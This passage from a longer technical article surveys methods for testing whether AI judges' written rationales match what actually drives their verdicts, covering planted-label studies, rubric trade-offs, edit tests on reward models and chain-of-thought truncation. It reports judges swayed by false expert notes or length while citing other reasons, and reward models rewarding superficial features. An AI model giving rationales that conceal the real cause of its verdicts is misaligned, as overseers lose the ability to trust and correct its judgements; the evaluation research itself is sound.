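*The Judge Who Never Admits* does not show that the judge knows about the label's influence and keeps quiet, although its title suggests this. A model might leave out the label because it cannot report what influenced it, because its training discouraged such remarks, or because the prompt asked only about the merits of the response. All of these would give the same acknowledgement rate of zero.

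If the verdict did not change, a judge's failure to mention the label is much weaker evidence. The label may have had no effect, in which case a faithful rationale need not mention it. It may also have shifted the probability of the verdict without changing the winner, so an evaluator who can see the probabilities should compare those too. Failing to mention a label that had no effect also doesn't show that the judge would report a cue that did. This probably applies to the judges' silence about gender labels.

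### Whether a mention is an admission

*The Judge Who Never Admits* uses a looser definition of acknowledgement than *The Silent Judge*. It counts explicit references to the cue, whereas the earlier paper required the rationale to mention the cue as a reason. The difference matters because a judge can refer to a label in several ways:

- "The newer response reflects current knowledge" gives the label as a reason.
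- "Although Response 2 is more recent, Response 1 is clearer" mentions the label and gives a reason for choosing the other response.
- "The author's ethnicity has no bearing on the quality of the answer" rejects the label as a reason.

Only the first is an admission. The third would be false if the label had changed the verdict. A simple search for the cue would count all three as acknowledgements, and the paper does not explain how its team counted acknowledgements.

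The results for ethnicity suggest that many rationales mentioned the cue even though it had not affected the verdict. On ELI5, Gemma mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% of its rationales and Qwen did so in 46%, but Gemma's verdicts shifted by 0 points and Qwen's by only −3. The judges may have disregarded the labels, much like the judges that mentioned citations and then declared a tie. But these shifts are differences in selection rates, so they could also be small because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. If ethnicity changed 12 verdicts in one direction and 12 in the other, the reported shift would be zero.

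A search can also miss an admission or flag a phrase that isn't one. For example, "more up to date" may refer to the date label or to something in the text of the answer. Running the same search on rationales from unlabelled prompts would show how often such phrases appear when there is no label to acknowledge. For the remaining cases, somebody has to read the rationales and record whether each one gives the label as a reason, rejects it or just describes it.

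### Newer judges

The judges in both label-swap papers are old by the standards of late 2026, and better models might be less influenced by labels or more likely to acknowledge them. No one seems to have published acknowledgement rates for late-2026 judges. Several recent papers do measure whether cues still change verdicts, which is the other half of the test.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges scored sets of story ingredients, such as events and characters, on a seven-point scale. The researchers labelled each set as chosen either by the judge itself or by "another language model", independently of who had really chosen it. All ten judges gave higher average scores to sets labelled as their own. The overall averages were about 4.9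 with that label and 4.5 with the other, whoever had really chosen the sets. Compared with the scores the judges gave without labels, the first label raised scores and the second lowered them. As in *Context Over Content*, the judges scored one item at a time rather than choosing between two.

A judge that can check facts can still be swayed by a planted cue. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that can run code or query a database to decide whether an AI agent has completed a task. The researchers added a note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached a verdict, always the opposite of the one the judge gave without the note. Where the judge had originally been right, the false note reversed its verdict in up to 40% of cases, depending on the judge and the dataset. The four judges included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7.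 The verdicts compared, with and without the note, were each the majority of three runs, which makes random variation a less likely explanation. In a related experiment on one judge, a note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length. *Context Over Content* lacked this kind of control.

Brown and colleagues also had a panel of three models compare the judge's work with and without the note. In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the panel found that the judge had investigated, reached the correct conclusion in its own words, and then given the verdict in the note. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location but still failed the agent. A reader of the whole record could notice that the findings don't support the verdict, even if the judge never named the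 note as its reason, but might miss this with only a short rationale.

The most relevant recent results on preference judgements come from *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), which tested judges including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Swapping the order of the responses hardly affected the 2026 judges. They were also less biased than typed decision models, which return a probability for each answer but no explanation. Other tests added a claim that most people preferred one response, or attached a made-up citation to it. To separate bias from chance, the researchers subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when they sent the same prompt twice.

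A judge can be right to change its verdict because of a made-up citation. Citing a book that does not exist is a defect, so a judge that recognises it has some reason to prefer the other response. Its rationale would then be faithful and correct if it gave the false citation as the reason, but would hide a good reason if it instead said that the other response was clearer. Lukassen and colleagues had these judges write a short explanation before each verdict, so the same design could be used to measure an acknowledgement rate for current models, in explanations written early enough to influence the verdict.

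## Editing the features the rationale cites

A planted cue can expose a cause that the rationale leaves out, but it does not test the stated reason. To test "because it is more accurate", an evaluator has to change the accuracy of an answer and see whether the verdict changes. Before making that edit, the evaluator should check from the text alone whether the stated criteria could have produced the verdict, which takes less work.

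### Whether the stated criteria decide the winner

Developers often give a judge a rubric, a list of criteria such as accuracy and brevity, and the judge goes through the list in its rationale. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* that such a list may not determine a winner. In their example, a user asks how to get to campus. Answer A mentions walking and the bus and adds that walking is free. Answer B recommends one option in a few words.

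| Criterion | A | B | Weights that favour A | Weights that favour B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names two travel options | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Total score | | | A 0.70, B 0.30 | A 0.30, B 0.70 |

The rubric gives no weights, so either set of weights is consistent with it. If a rationale lists which answer passed each criterion and then names B as the winner, it leaves out the deciding step, which is that brevity counted for more than coverage. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion". The term refers to a gap in the stated argument, not to what went on inside the judge.

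To check for the gap, let x_k be +1 if A is better on criterion k, −1 if B is better and 0 if they are equal, and let w_k be the criterion's weight. A's advantage is the sum of w_k × x_k. The rubric supports A only if this sum is positive for every permitted set of weights, and B only if it is always negative. In the campus example, the sum can range from −0.4 to +0.4, so the rubric supports neither.

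Pan and colleagues mostly use a simpler version, the strict Pareto rule. An answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer is better on something, the judge should not pick a winner. An evaluator can apply the rule to a rationale by hand, noting which answer it describes as better on each criterion. If the losing answer is better on any criterion, a complete rationale also has to explain why that criterion counted for less.

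The researchers built a benchmark, TradeoffBench, from simple questions whose answers a program can check for correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In one test, the judges received a correct list of which answer was better on each criterion instead of the answers themselves, along with the strict Pareto rule and an explicit ban on weights and majority voting. Six open-weight models, answering without reasoning, made no mistakes when one answer dominated or the two were equal. On the 1,345 pairs with conflicting criteria, they wrongly named a winner in 8.9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81.1% (GLM-4-9B) of cases. Across the six models, 577 of these choices went to the same answer in both orders, and all of them favoured the answer that won on more criteria, as the banned majority vote would. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in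 9,720 judgements.

Reasoning did not make judges disclose their trade-offs, though. GPT-6.1 Sol judged 200 pairs of answers with conflicting criteria, in both orders, using a rubric that left the trade-offs open. It named a winner in 176 of 400 judgements. In all 176, its assessments rated each answer better on at least one criterion. In 119 of them (68%), it stated no premise for resolving the conflict. When the prompt stated the strict Pareto rule, it never named a winner for these pairs, although that prompt also asked for a different output format.

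A judge can also pass this check because of how it assesses the criteria. MultiPref is a dataset in which four people compare each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs from it in which all four people agreed that each answer was better on at least one criterion. Under the explicit rule, GPT-6.1 Sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgements, and three Qwen models did so more often. Each time, the judge had assessed the winner as better on at least one criterion and worse on none, so the verdict followed from the stated criteria. The judges may have seen the answers differently from the raters, or they may have preferred one answer overall and therefore assessed it more favourably on every criterion. The text alone does not show which explanation is right.

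When a person gave the label, the criterion scores must come from the same person. Pan and colleagues applied the strict Pareto rule to each rater's scores in MultiPref, and the rule contradicted that rater's overall choice in only 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average scores of the other three raters instead, it contradicted the choice in 28.8%. A model that explains somebody's label by how most people would assess the answers will therefore often use the wrong scores.

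The rationale in the running example, "It is more accurate", passes the check easily because it cites one criterion, accuracy, and the judge claims that accuracy favours the winner. Testing that claim requires editing the feature the rationale cites.

### How the edit test works

For the verdict "B, because it is more accurate", the steps are:

1. Run the judge several times on the original pair and record how often it picks B, or the probability it gives to B.
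2. Change B's accuracy, keep everything else as close to the original as possible, and run the judge again.
3. Go back to the original B, change a feature that the rationale did not cite, such as length, and run the judge again.
4. Go back once more, reword B without changing any feature of interest, and run the judge again.
5. Compare the three changes.

The rewording in step 4 shows how much editing alone changes the verdict. The length edit in step 3 helps show whether the rationale named the main cause or only a minor one.

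The test can support two different claims about a cited feature. The feature is *necessary* for the verdict if the judge would have chosen differently without it. It is *sufficient* if the judge would have reached the same verdict with that feature as the only remaining difference between the answers. Over many pairs, these become rates:

necessity rate = verdicts that reverse when the cited feature is removed / verdicts whose rationale cites it

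sufficiency rate = verdicts that survive when only the cited feature still differs / verdicts whose rationale cites it

Take the earlier example of a judge that favoured B by a margin of 0.8, made up of B's length (+1.0), its false moonlight figure (+0.3), its tone (+0.2) and its second place in the order (−0.7). If B stays in second place throughout, the results are:

| Feature | Margin for B without it | Necessary? | Margin for B with this feature alone | Sufficient? |
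| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greater length | −0.2 | yes | +0.3 | yes |
| False figure | +0.5 | no | −0.4 | no |
| Assured tone | +0.6 | no | −0.5 | no |

Sufficiency depends on what the evaluator holds fixed. If the evaluator averages over both orders so that position cancels out, the false figure alone gives B a margin of +0.3 and is sufficient. A report of the test should therefore state how the evaluator handled the other differences.

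Testing only for necessity would be misleading for the judge described earlier, which picks B if it is longer or seems to contain more facts. When B has both advantages, removing either one would not change the choice, so only the sufficiency test would detect them.

It also helps to record changes in probability, not only whether the preference reverses. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, used model editing to produce pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations and tested which metrics could distinguish them. Continuous metrics generally did better than yes-or-no ones, although they could be sensitive to noise and to the choice of model.

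### What edit tests found in reward models

Jiang and colleagues applied this approach to reward models in 2024 to produce contrastive explanations. For each of 15 attributes, such as correctness, assertiveness and verbosity, a language model rewrites the winning response to make it worse and the losing response to make it better. A rewrite that reverses the reward model's preference is a *counterfactual*, and one that leaves it unchanged is a *semifactual*. An attribute's *preference flip rate* is the share of comparisons in which its rewrite reverses the preference.

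In one example from Jiang and colleagues, two reward models reached the same verdict on different grounds, which the verdicts alone could not reveal. Both preferred a response that withheld private information about a phone number to one that tried to find the number's owner. Rewriting the preferred response to be less appropriate, less relevant or less assertive reversed the first model's preference. Among the five changes that lowered the second model's score most, only those that worsened sensitivity or informativeness reversed its preference. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the first model had missed the privacy problem and was rewarding manner and helpfulness.

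The method often fails to find a reversal in long responses. On two datasets of short responses, at least one rewrite of each response reversed the preference in 69% and 80% of comparisons. On a dataset with responses of about 800 words, this happened in 33% of comparisons. The method also tests only the attributes on the list.

RewardExplainer, by He and colleagues, works with open-ended reasons. A small language model first learns to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. It then generates several candidate reasons for each preference, and another model edits the responses to run the two-way test described earlier. The researchers call the edit to the losing response ADD, the edit to the winning response REMOVE, and success in both directions BOTH.

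The explainer then trains on the outcomes, learning to prefer reasons that passed BOTH to reasons that did not. He and colleagues evaluated it on 300 new pairs with three reasons each. For the reward model FsfairX, the pass rates were:

| Source of the reasons | ADD | REMOVE | BOTH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardExplainer (Qwen3-4B) | 65.33% | 58.55% | 48.44% |
| GPT-4o | 45.64% | 43.51% | 35.57% |
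| Contrastive explanations | 27.44% | 28.33% | 21.05% |

The gap between the same small model and GPT-4o as explainers was narrower on the other two reward models, at 41.43% against 35.00% on one and 42.86% against 38.11% on the other.

These tests are weaker than tests of necessity and sufficiency because any change in the right direction counts, even a small one that does not reverse the preference. If edits moved scores up or down at random, half of the reasons would pass ADD, half would pass REMOVE and a quarter would pass BOTH. The results for contrastive explanations are below these rates, probably because reasons that did not fit the responses counted as failures, so the comparison with chance is only rough.

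RewardExplainer also has an advantage in this evaluation because He and colleagues trained it to pass the same kind of test. It may have learned which behaviours a reward model usually scores highly, but not which of them decided the preference in a given pair. If a reward model gives higher scores to numbered lists, "uses a numbered list" will pass in most pairs where it applies, even if something else mattered much more. The three tests would not detect this because they do not compare the cited behaviour with those the explanation leaves out.

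Some published examples contain enough detail to apply the stricter standard. In one, the task was to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. The first response worked through several steps to reach v = 24, and the second gave v = 4 with no working. Both are wrong (v = −1). The reward model scored them 4.8 and 2.4, and the explainer cited the step-by-step working. Removing the steps lowered the first response's score by 3.6 points, which took it below the second, so the working was necessary for the preference. Adding steps to the second response raised its score by 1.3 points, which was not enough to win. The explainer identified a real cause of the preference, but steps that lead to a wrong answer are a poor reason for a high score.

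He and colleagues also used the explanations to repair reward models. In pairs where the reward model disagreed with people, they looked for reasons that passed BOTH and kept the superficial ones, such as padding and formal wording. They then trained the reward model on pairs in which the worse response had these features. On a benchmark of reward hacking, where responses earn high scores without deserving them, this raised FsfairX's score from 70.2 to 77.8, compared with 74.8 after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The advantage over ordinary data was smaller for the other two reward models, at 2.5 and 0.4 points.

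### When one edit changes several features

An edit test can attribute an effect to accuracy only if the edit changed accuracy and little else, which is hard to achieve in ordinary prose. In another example from He and colleagues, the prompt was "Why can cattle fly?" and the cited behaviour was answering directly before giving context. For ADD, the editing model put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of the losing response, and the response's score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The original response was muddled and implied that cattle have wings, so the edit made it clearer and more accurate as well as more direct. Any of these changes could explain the rise.

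The REMOVE edit gave better evidence that directness mattered. It moved the statement that cattle cannot fly from the start of the winning response to the end of the explanation without changing the facts, and the score fell from 7.1 to 5.8.

He et al. had two models rate the quality of the edits to 50 pairs, and the average ratings were above 9 out of 10. One of the raters was the model that had written the edits. High ratings also would not rule out the problem with the cattle edit, because the editor had followed its instructions.

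Edits to short texts often change a large proportion of the text. Jiang and colleagues report an average word-level edit distance of 0.61 to 0.65 on the datasets with short responses, compared with 0.31 on the long responses. If these figures are shares of the words, as they appear to be, a typical rewrite changed more than half of a short response.

The simplest way to check an edit for unwanted changes is to compare the original and edited versions on every feature that might matter. A program can count the words, and a rater who does not know the purpose of the edit can score both versions for accuracy, detail, tone and fluency. If an edit meant to shorten B also made it seem less detailed, the evaluator should redo the edit or report both changes.

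Another check is to change the same feature in different ways. For example, an evaluator can make the answers equally long by cutting B or padding A. Cutting B might remove useful detail, and padding A might make it tedious. If both edits reduce B's win rate by a similar amount, length is a more likely cause than either side effect.

The editing model may also leave its own traces, such as smoother wording. He and colleagues mention a 2024 method, RATE, that corrects for this by having the editor change a feature and then change it back. The evaluator compares the two rewritten versions, which contain similar traces of the editor, instead of comparing a rewrite with the original.

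Deleting a feature and replacing it can have very different effects. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, studied reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems for correctness. When one of these models picked the best of 16 solutions to each problem, its picks were correct 66.5% of the time on average, and 66.1% with the problem statement deleted. In another setup, a different reward model chose from eight solutions by a weaker solver. Its picks were correct 35.2% of the time with the problem statement, 32.2% without it, and 24.0% when the researchers substituted the statement of a different problem. That last result was slightly worse than the 24.8% the solver achieved with no selection.

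The second reward model was evidently using the statement, since the wrong one hurt its performance so much. A worked solution usually repeats the important numbers, so deleting the statement removes little information. The same could happen if a judge wrote that B "answers the question best" and an evaluator tested this by deleting the question. If the verdict stayed the same, the judge might still have inferred the question from the answers and compared B with that. Substituting a different question would be a better test.

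### Finding unmentioned features to edit

To compare cited features with uncited ones, an evaluator must first choose which uncited features to test. The 15 attributes of Jiang and colleagues are a reasonable starting list. Gajcin and colleagues instead derive candidates from a judge's own decisions on many inputs. Their first method, CLoVE, explains individual decisions with a "because" part and a "despite" part. For example, the explanation might be that a judge flagged a question about building a weapon in Minecraft because of the request to make a weapon, despite the video-game context. A second method, GloVE, groups similar reasons from many such explanations, labels each group, and merges the groups into a short set of rules for the judge as a whole.

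They tested the rules on two judges that detect harmful content, using seven datasets. The rules reproduced between 57% and 98% of the judges' decisions. Some of the highest figures come from HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which consist of harmful prompts, so the rule "everything is harmful" would also have done well there. On XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that look similar, the rules matched 74% of one judge's decisions and 60% of the other's. The rules did not help people much in predicting a judge's decisions. In a study with 18 participants, those who saw the GloVE rules predicted 60% of the decisions correctly, compared with 58% for those who saw rules from an older method.

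CLoVE's word-based check, described earlier, does not involve editing a concept to see whether the decision changes, although the paper describes CLoVE as verifying that its concepts are "causally sufficient to flip the outcome". Its rules are therefore better treated as a list of features worth editing. For a preference judge, one such rule might be "prefers the answer with more sections", which an evaluator could test on new pairs.

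### Comparing stated with measured importance

Suppose an evaluator collects 200 pairs like the one about sunlight. In each, A is short and correct, while B is longer and contains one error. The judge picks B in 70% of them. The evaluator then makes two edited versions of every pair, one in which the answers are equally long and one in which B's error is corrected, and counts the features that the original rationales cite:

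| Feature | Rationales that cite it | Edit | B's win rate after the edit | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 80% | Correct B's error | 73% | +3 points |
| Length | 5% | Make the answers equally long | 52% | −18 points |

Each edit removes the whole difference between the answers on one feature, so the two changes are reasonably comparable. Cutting a few words from B would be too small a change to compare fairly with removing a glaring error.

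B's wins fall from 140 to 104 when the lengths are equal, so at least 36 verdicts depended on B's extra length. Only 10 of the 200 rationales mention length. At least 26 of those 36 verdicts therefore came with a rationale that omitted a feature B needed to win.

Accuracy appears in 160 rationales. At most 60 of these can accompany verdicts for A, so at least 100 of the 140 rationales for B cite accuracy, even though B is the answer with the error. Correcting the error gained B a net six wins, which could easily be chance. If 16 verdicts moved towards B and 10 moved away, for example, random changes alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in three.

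These figures show that the rationales greatly understate the role of length, but not that the judge gave no weight to accuracy, because it may not have detected the errors. If it treated the twelve-second figure for moonlight as a correct extra fact, replacing it with the true figure would earn B the same credit as before. The win rate would then stay about the same even if apparent accuracy mattered a great deal.

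A better test would change how accurate B seems to the judge. The evaluator could replace the false claim with a neutral sentence of the same length, which would remove any credit B got for it. If B's win rate then dropped to 55%, the rationales would have cited a real cause and omitted another of similar size. If it stayed near 70%, the false claim would have had little effect. The evaluator could also ask the judge in a separate prompt whether individual claims are true, and then insert errors the judge is known to catch. That would show whether accuracy affects the judge's preferences at all, though not whether it is why the judge preferred B to A.

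If many more rationales cited length, the evaluator would have to count those citations separately among the pairs where the edit changed the verdict, just as they would count acknowledgements of a planted cue.

### Editing the errors an explanation lists

Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, edited the judge's explanation and left the response unchanged. Their judges scored single summaries and stories from 1 to 5, so they made no preference judgements. Each judge first listed the errors it found, with the passage, a reason it was an error and a severity rating for each, and then gave an overall score. The researchers changed the list and had the judge produce the score again. If the errors determined the score, making them more severe should lower it.

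The researchers tested three open-weight models (Nemotron 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B) on three datasets. Raising every severity rating by one point changed between 13% and 34% of the scores. Rewriting the explanations to sound more or less serious often had a larger effect than changing the ratings. The researchers also added an error of maximum severity that covered the whole text and was described as completely compromising its quality. Even then, 56% to 81% of the story scores stayed the same. Removing errors from the list lowered the score in a few cases, usually 1% to 3%.

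Terentowicz and colleagues conclude that these explanations have limited faithfulness, but some of the scores could have stayed the same for other reasons. A text that already has the lowest score cannot fall further, and a small change in severity may not change a score on a five-point scale. The judge could also still see the text, so it was arguably right to disregard an invented critical error in a good story. The cases in which removing errors lowered the score are harder to reconcile with faithful explanations.

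Developers can avoid the problem by calculating the score from the listed errors, as the earlier metric TIGERScore does by adding up penalties. The explanation then determines the score by construction, although Terentowicz and colleagues report that this lowers agreement with human judgements. It also doesn't show why the model listed those errors and penalties.

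## Checking whether the written reasoning produces the verdict

Some judges reason in writing before they give a verdict, so the reasoning can influence the choice. To test whether it does, an evaluator can edit the reasoning, leave both responses unchanged, and have the judge continue from the edited text to a verdict. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the main tests of this kind for models that answer questions. An evaluator can run the same tests on a judge.

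### How to change the reasoning

Suppose a judge compares the two answers about sunlight, picks B, and writes this beforehand:

1. Both answers give the correct time for sunlight.
2. B also gives a correct time for moonlight.
3. A does not explain the distance.
4. B is therefore the better answer.

The evaluator can change these sentences in several ways:

| Change | Example | If the verdict stays B | If the verdict changes to A |
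| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut the reasoning short | Keep sentence 1 and ask for a verdict | The judge can reach B without the later sentences | The later sentences made a difference |
| Delete a step | Remove sentence 2 | The judge did not need that step, or another step made up for it | The judge needed that step to reach B |
| Corrupt a step | Write in sentence 1 that B gives the wrong time for sunlight, and let the judge continue | The judge ignored the error, corrected it or gave it little weight | The error, or what the judge wrote after it, affected the verdict |
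| Substitute other reasoning | Supply an argument for A | The judge's reading of the answers outweighed the argument | An argument in this position can override that reading |

The evaluator must remove sentence 4 before running any of these tests, because it names the winner. A judge that copied it into the verdict would seem to depend on its reasoning even if the first three sentences had no effect. The evaluator should also rerun the judge with the original text to see how often the verdict changes by chance. If the judge can think privately before it answers, the evaluator should turn that feature off, or the judge may redo the reasoning. For the substitution test, a good source of text is another run in which the same judge picked A, since the argument will be in the judge's usual style.

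### The original experiments

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 chains of thought for each question, most of them three to six sentences long. They truncated each chain after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer each time. They plotted how often this answer matched the one the model gave after its full reasoning. The area above this curve is zero if truncating the text never changes the answer, and grows as the model depends more on the text.

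In the corruption test, another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and the original model wrote the rest. One question said that 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The edit changed 24% to 20%, and the model then calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. The options did not include 6%, and the model chose 4.67%.

| Task | Area for cutting | Area for mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
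| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the answer to more than 60% of the algebra questions, but to fewer than 10% on ARC Easy and two other sets of science questions. On the logic questions, the answers depended heavily on the written reasoning, even though it hardly improved accuracy. A judge that reasons first may therefore be using its reasoning even if it is no more accurate than one that answers directly.

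In a further test, rows of dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy, so the extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit of the reasoning. In another, paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the model was probably not hiding useful information in its exact wording.

### Why dependence differs from faithfulness

A verdict can depend entirely on reasoning that gives a false account of it. Suppose a judge picks the longer answer in 80% of pairs, always after writing that this answer is more accurate. The evaluator shortens the longer answer and tries two versions of the test:

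| Answer | Reasoning, without its concluding sentence | How often the judge picks that answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | The judge's own | 80% |
| Shortened | Newly written by the judge | 50% |
| Shortened | Carried over from the original pair | 78% |

Length is worth 30 percentage points, and 28 of them disappear only when the judge writes new reasoning. Length mostly works by leading the judge to write that the answer is accurate, and the judge then follows what it wrote. Cutting or corrupting this text would change many verdicts, but the text never mentions length. (The carried-over reasoning must still fit the shortened answer, so the edit should cut padding and keep the claims.)

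Written reasoning can also give the real reason for a verdict without producing it. A judge might notice B's error about moonlight at once, settle on A, and then write that B is wrong about moonlight. Deleting that sentence would not change the verdict, because the judge can still read B, but the sentence is still a true report. Lanham and colleagues note that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that reasoning can affect the answer without being faithful. When changes to the written reasoning have no effect, an evaluator can still test the stated reason by editing the response.

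Some researchers use "faithful" more loosely. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies the dots test to answers that followed a planted hint without mentioning it. It replaces the chain of thought with a single "..." and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. A chain could pass this test and still omit the hint, so the result should be reported alongside an acknowledgement rate.

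### The study of "decorative" reasoning

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied the deletion test to 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They split each model's reasoning into sentences and measured two things:

necessity = steps whose removal changes the answer / all steps

sufficiency = steps that lead to the original answer when shown alone / all steps

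Here, necessity and sufficiency are properties of sentences in the reasoning, not of a response's features as in the previous section. Basu and Chakraborty combine them into a score, necessity × (1 − sufficiency). If two of six steps each change the answer when removed, and one of the six is enough alone to produce it, the score is 0.33 × 0.83, or 0.28.

| Model | Sentiment: necessity | Sentiment: sufficiency | Mathematics: necessity | Mathematics: sufficiency |
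| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

They call reasoning *genuine* if it raises accuracy by more than 20 points and more than 20% of its steps are necessary. If it raises accuracy that much but few of its steps are necessary, they call it *scaffolding*. If it meets neither condition, they call it *decorative*. Kimi's reasoning on mathematics counts as scaffolding because it raised accuracy by 94 points but only 1.4% of its steps were necessary. GPT-5.4's reasoning about sentiment counts as decorative.

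The low necessity figures are believable for easy tasks, but they are weaker evidence about individual steps than the definitions suggest. In the sentiment test, the prompt contained the film review as well as the remaining steps. A model can tell from the words "very, very slow" that a review is negative, whichever steps it sees. High sufficiency therefore mostly means that the model did not need the reasoning.

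The figures for o4-mini are harder to believe. Sentiment has only two possible answers here, so a model that guessed would match its original answer about half the time. Given the review and one of its own steps, o4-mini reportedly did so 1.6% of the time, and shuffling its steps changed 91% of its answers. More likely, many of its test outputs were empty or unreadable and were counted as changed answers, which would also inflate its necessity. Kimi's 3% accuracy on sentiment without reasoning is suspicious for the same reason, although Basu and Chakraborty tried several prompt formats and concluded that the model really could not do the task. They did find an error of this kind in the program that read Claude's answers on topic classification, and correcting it cut Claude's necessity on that task from 73% to 3.5%.

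Deleting one step at a time misses steps that can substitute for each other, just as editing one feature of a response at a time can miss interchangeable features. Basu and Chakraborty's answer to this objection misreads their own bound, which is that necessity can be at most 1/k if a model has k independent routes to its answer. They infer that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes, which would be absurd. The bound actually implies at most 1,000 routes, and two are enough to bring necessity down to zero. An evaluator can deal with redundancy by deleting several steps together.

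All six tasks in the study are classification or question answering, and none involves comparing two responses. An additional experiment suggests that preference judgements might give different results. Claude's necessity was 3% on made-up reviews with a single clue, such as one negative word, but 35% on reviews with conflicting clues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 8% to 28%. Many response pairs also have features that favour different responses, so a judge may depend on its reasoning more for these pairs than for pairs with an obvious winner.

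### Applying the tests to judges

Published examples of these tests on preference judges are hard to find. Terentowicz and colleagues ran a similar test by editing lists of errors, but their judges scored single texts instead of comparing responses. Marioriyad and colleagues changed the labels on responses but did not edit the judge's text. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) looks for early commitment to a verdict in the judge's activations, without editing its reasoning.

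A simple first step is to compare a judge's verdicts when it explains itself before deciding with its verdicts when it explains itself afterwards. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) made a similar comparison in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, though their four models judged who was at fault in 1,200 versions of personal disputes from Reddit rather than making preference judgements. Verdicts under the structured prompts agreed only 67.6% of the time. But the prompts also differed in where the instructions appeared, so the figure does not isolate the effect of reasoning first. The models also changed their verdicts in 4% to 13% of cases when given the same prompt again.

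Measuring the verdict's probability can fail when the judge reasons first, though it might seem a more sensitive test. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) studied fact-checking judges that could call a claim supported, refuted, conflicting or short of evidence. The judges sometimes chose "supported" or "refuted" even though the evidence was mixed. To find out whether "conflicting" had been a close second, Xu measured token probabilities for one judge, gpt-oss-120b.

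In the first attempt, the judge had to answer with a single letter, but the most likely alternatives to that letter were punctuation and fragments of text, so the probabilities were not useful for comparing the verdicts. The second attempt used the normal format, with a field for reasoning followed by one for the verdict. Across 279 responses, the probability of the chosen verdict never fell below 0.99998. In the 57 cases where the judge had picked a side on mixed evidence, "conflicting" was not among the twenty most likely tokens.

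Xu concludes that the judge's written reasoning already contained the verdict, and that the verdict token only copied it. The token's near-certainty is therefore not evidence of how the judge reached that verdict.

An evaluator can get a more useful probability by stopping the judge before it states its conclusion. In the sunlight example, forced verdicts might give these results:

| Text the judge has written so far | Probability of B |
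| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.60 |
| Sentence 1 | 0.61 |
| Sentences 1 and 2 | 0.84 |
| Sentences 1 to 3 | 0.87 |
| Sentences 1 to 4 | 0.99999 |

The judge leaned towards B from the start, and the claim about moonlight moved it further. The last increase in its preference for B came from copying "B is therefore the better answer". Another option is to sample the whole response many times and count the verdicts. If the judge picks B in 14 of 20 runs, its choice is much less certain than it looks from the final token.

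### Locking the evidence before scoring

Another approach is to design the judge so that its verdict has to come from its written evidence. Tapwal and colleagues tested such a procedure on five open-weight judges with seven to nine billion parameters (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Zephyr). Each judge compared two summaries of a document. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries, so they usually differed little in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

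The researchers showed the judges labels saying which summary came from a language model and which from an older extraction method. There were five conditions:

- *Blind*: no labels.
- *Truth*: the labels the researchers treated as correct.
- *Flip*: the same labels swapped.
- *Placebo*: official-looking badges that carried no information.
- *Reveal-after*: a verdict with flipped labels, then a second verdict once the judge had seen the true ones.

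They also compared three protocols. In the first, the judge gave a direct verdict with a short explanation. In the second, it considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge wrote notes on each criterion with supporting quotations. The notes were then locked, and the judge used them to score the summaries and added up the scores.

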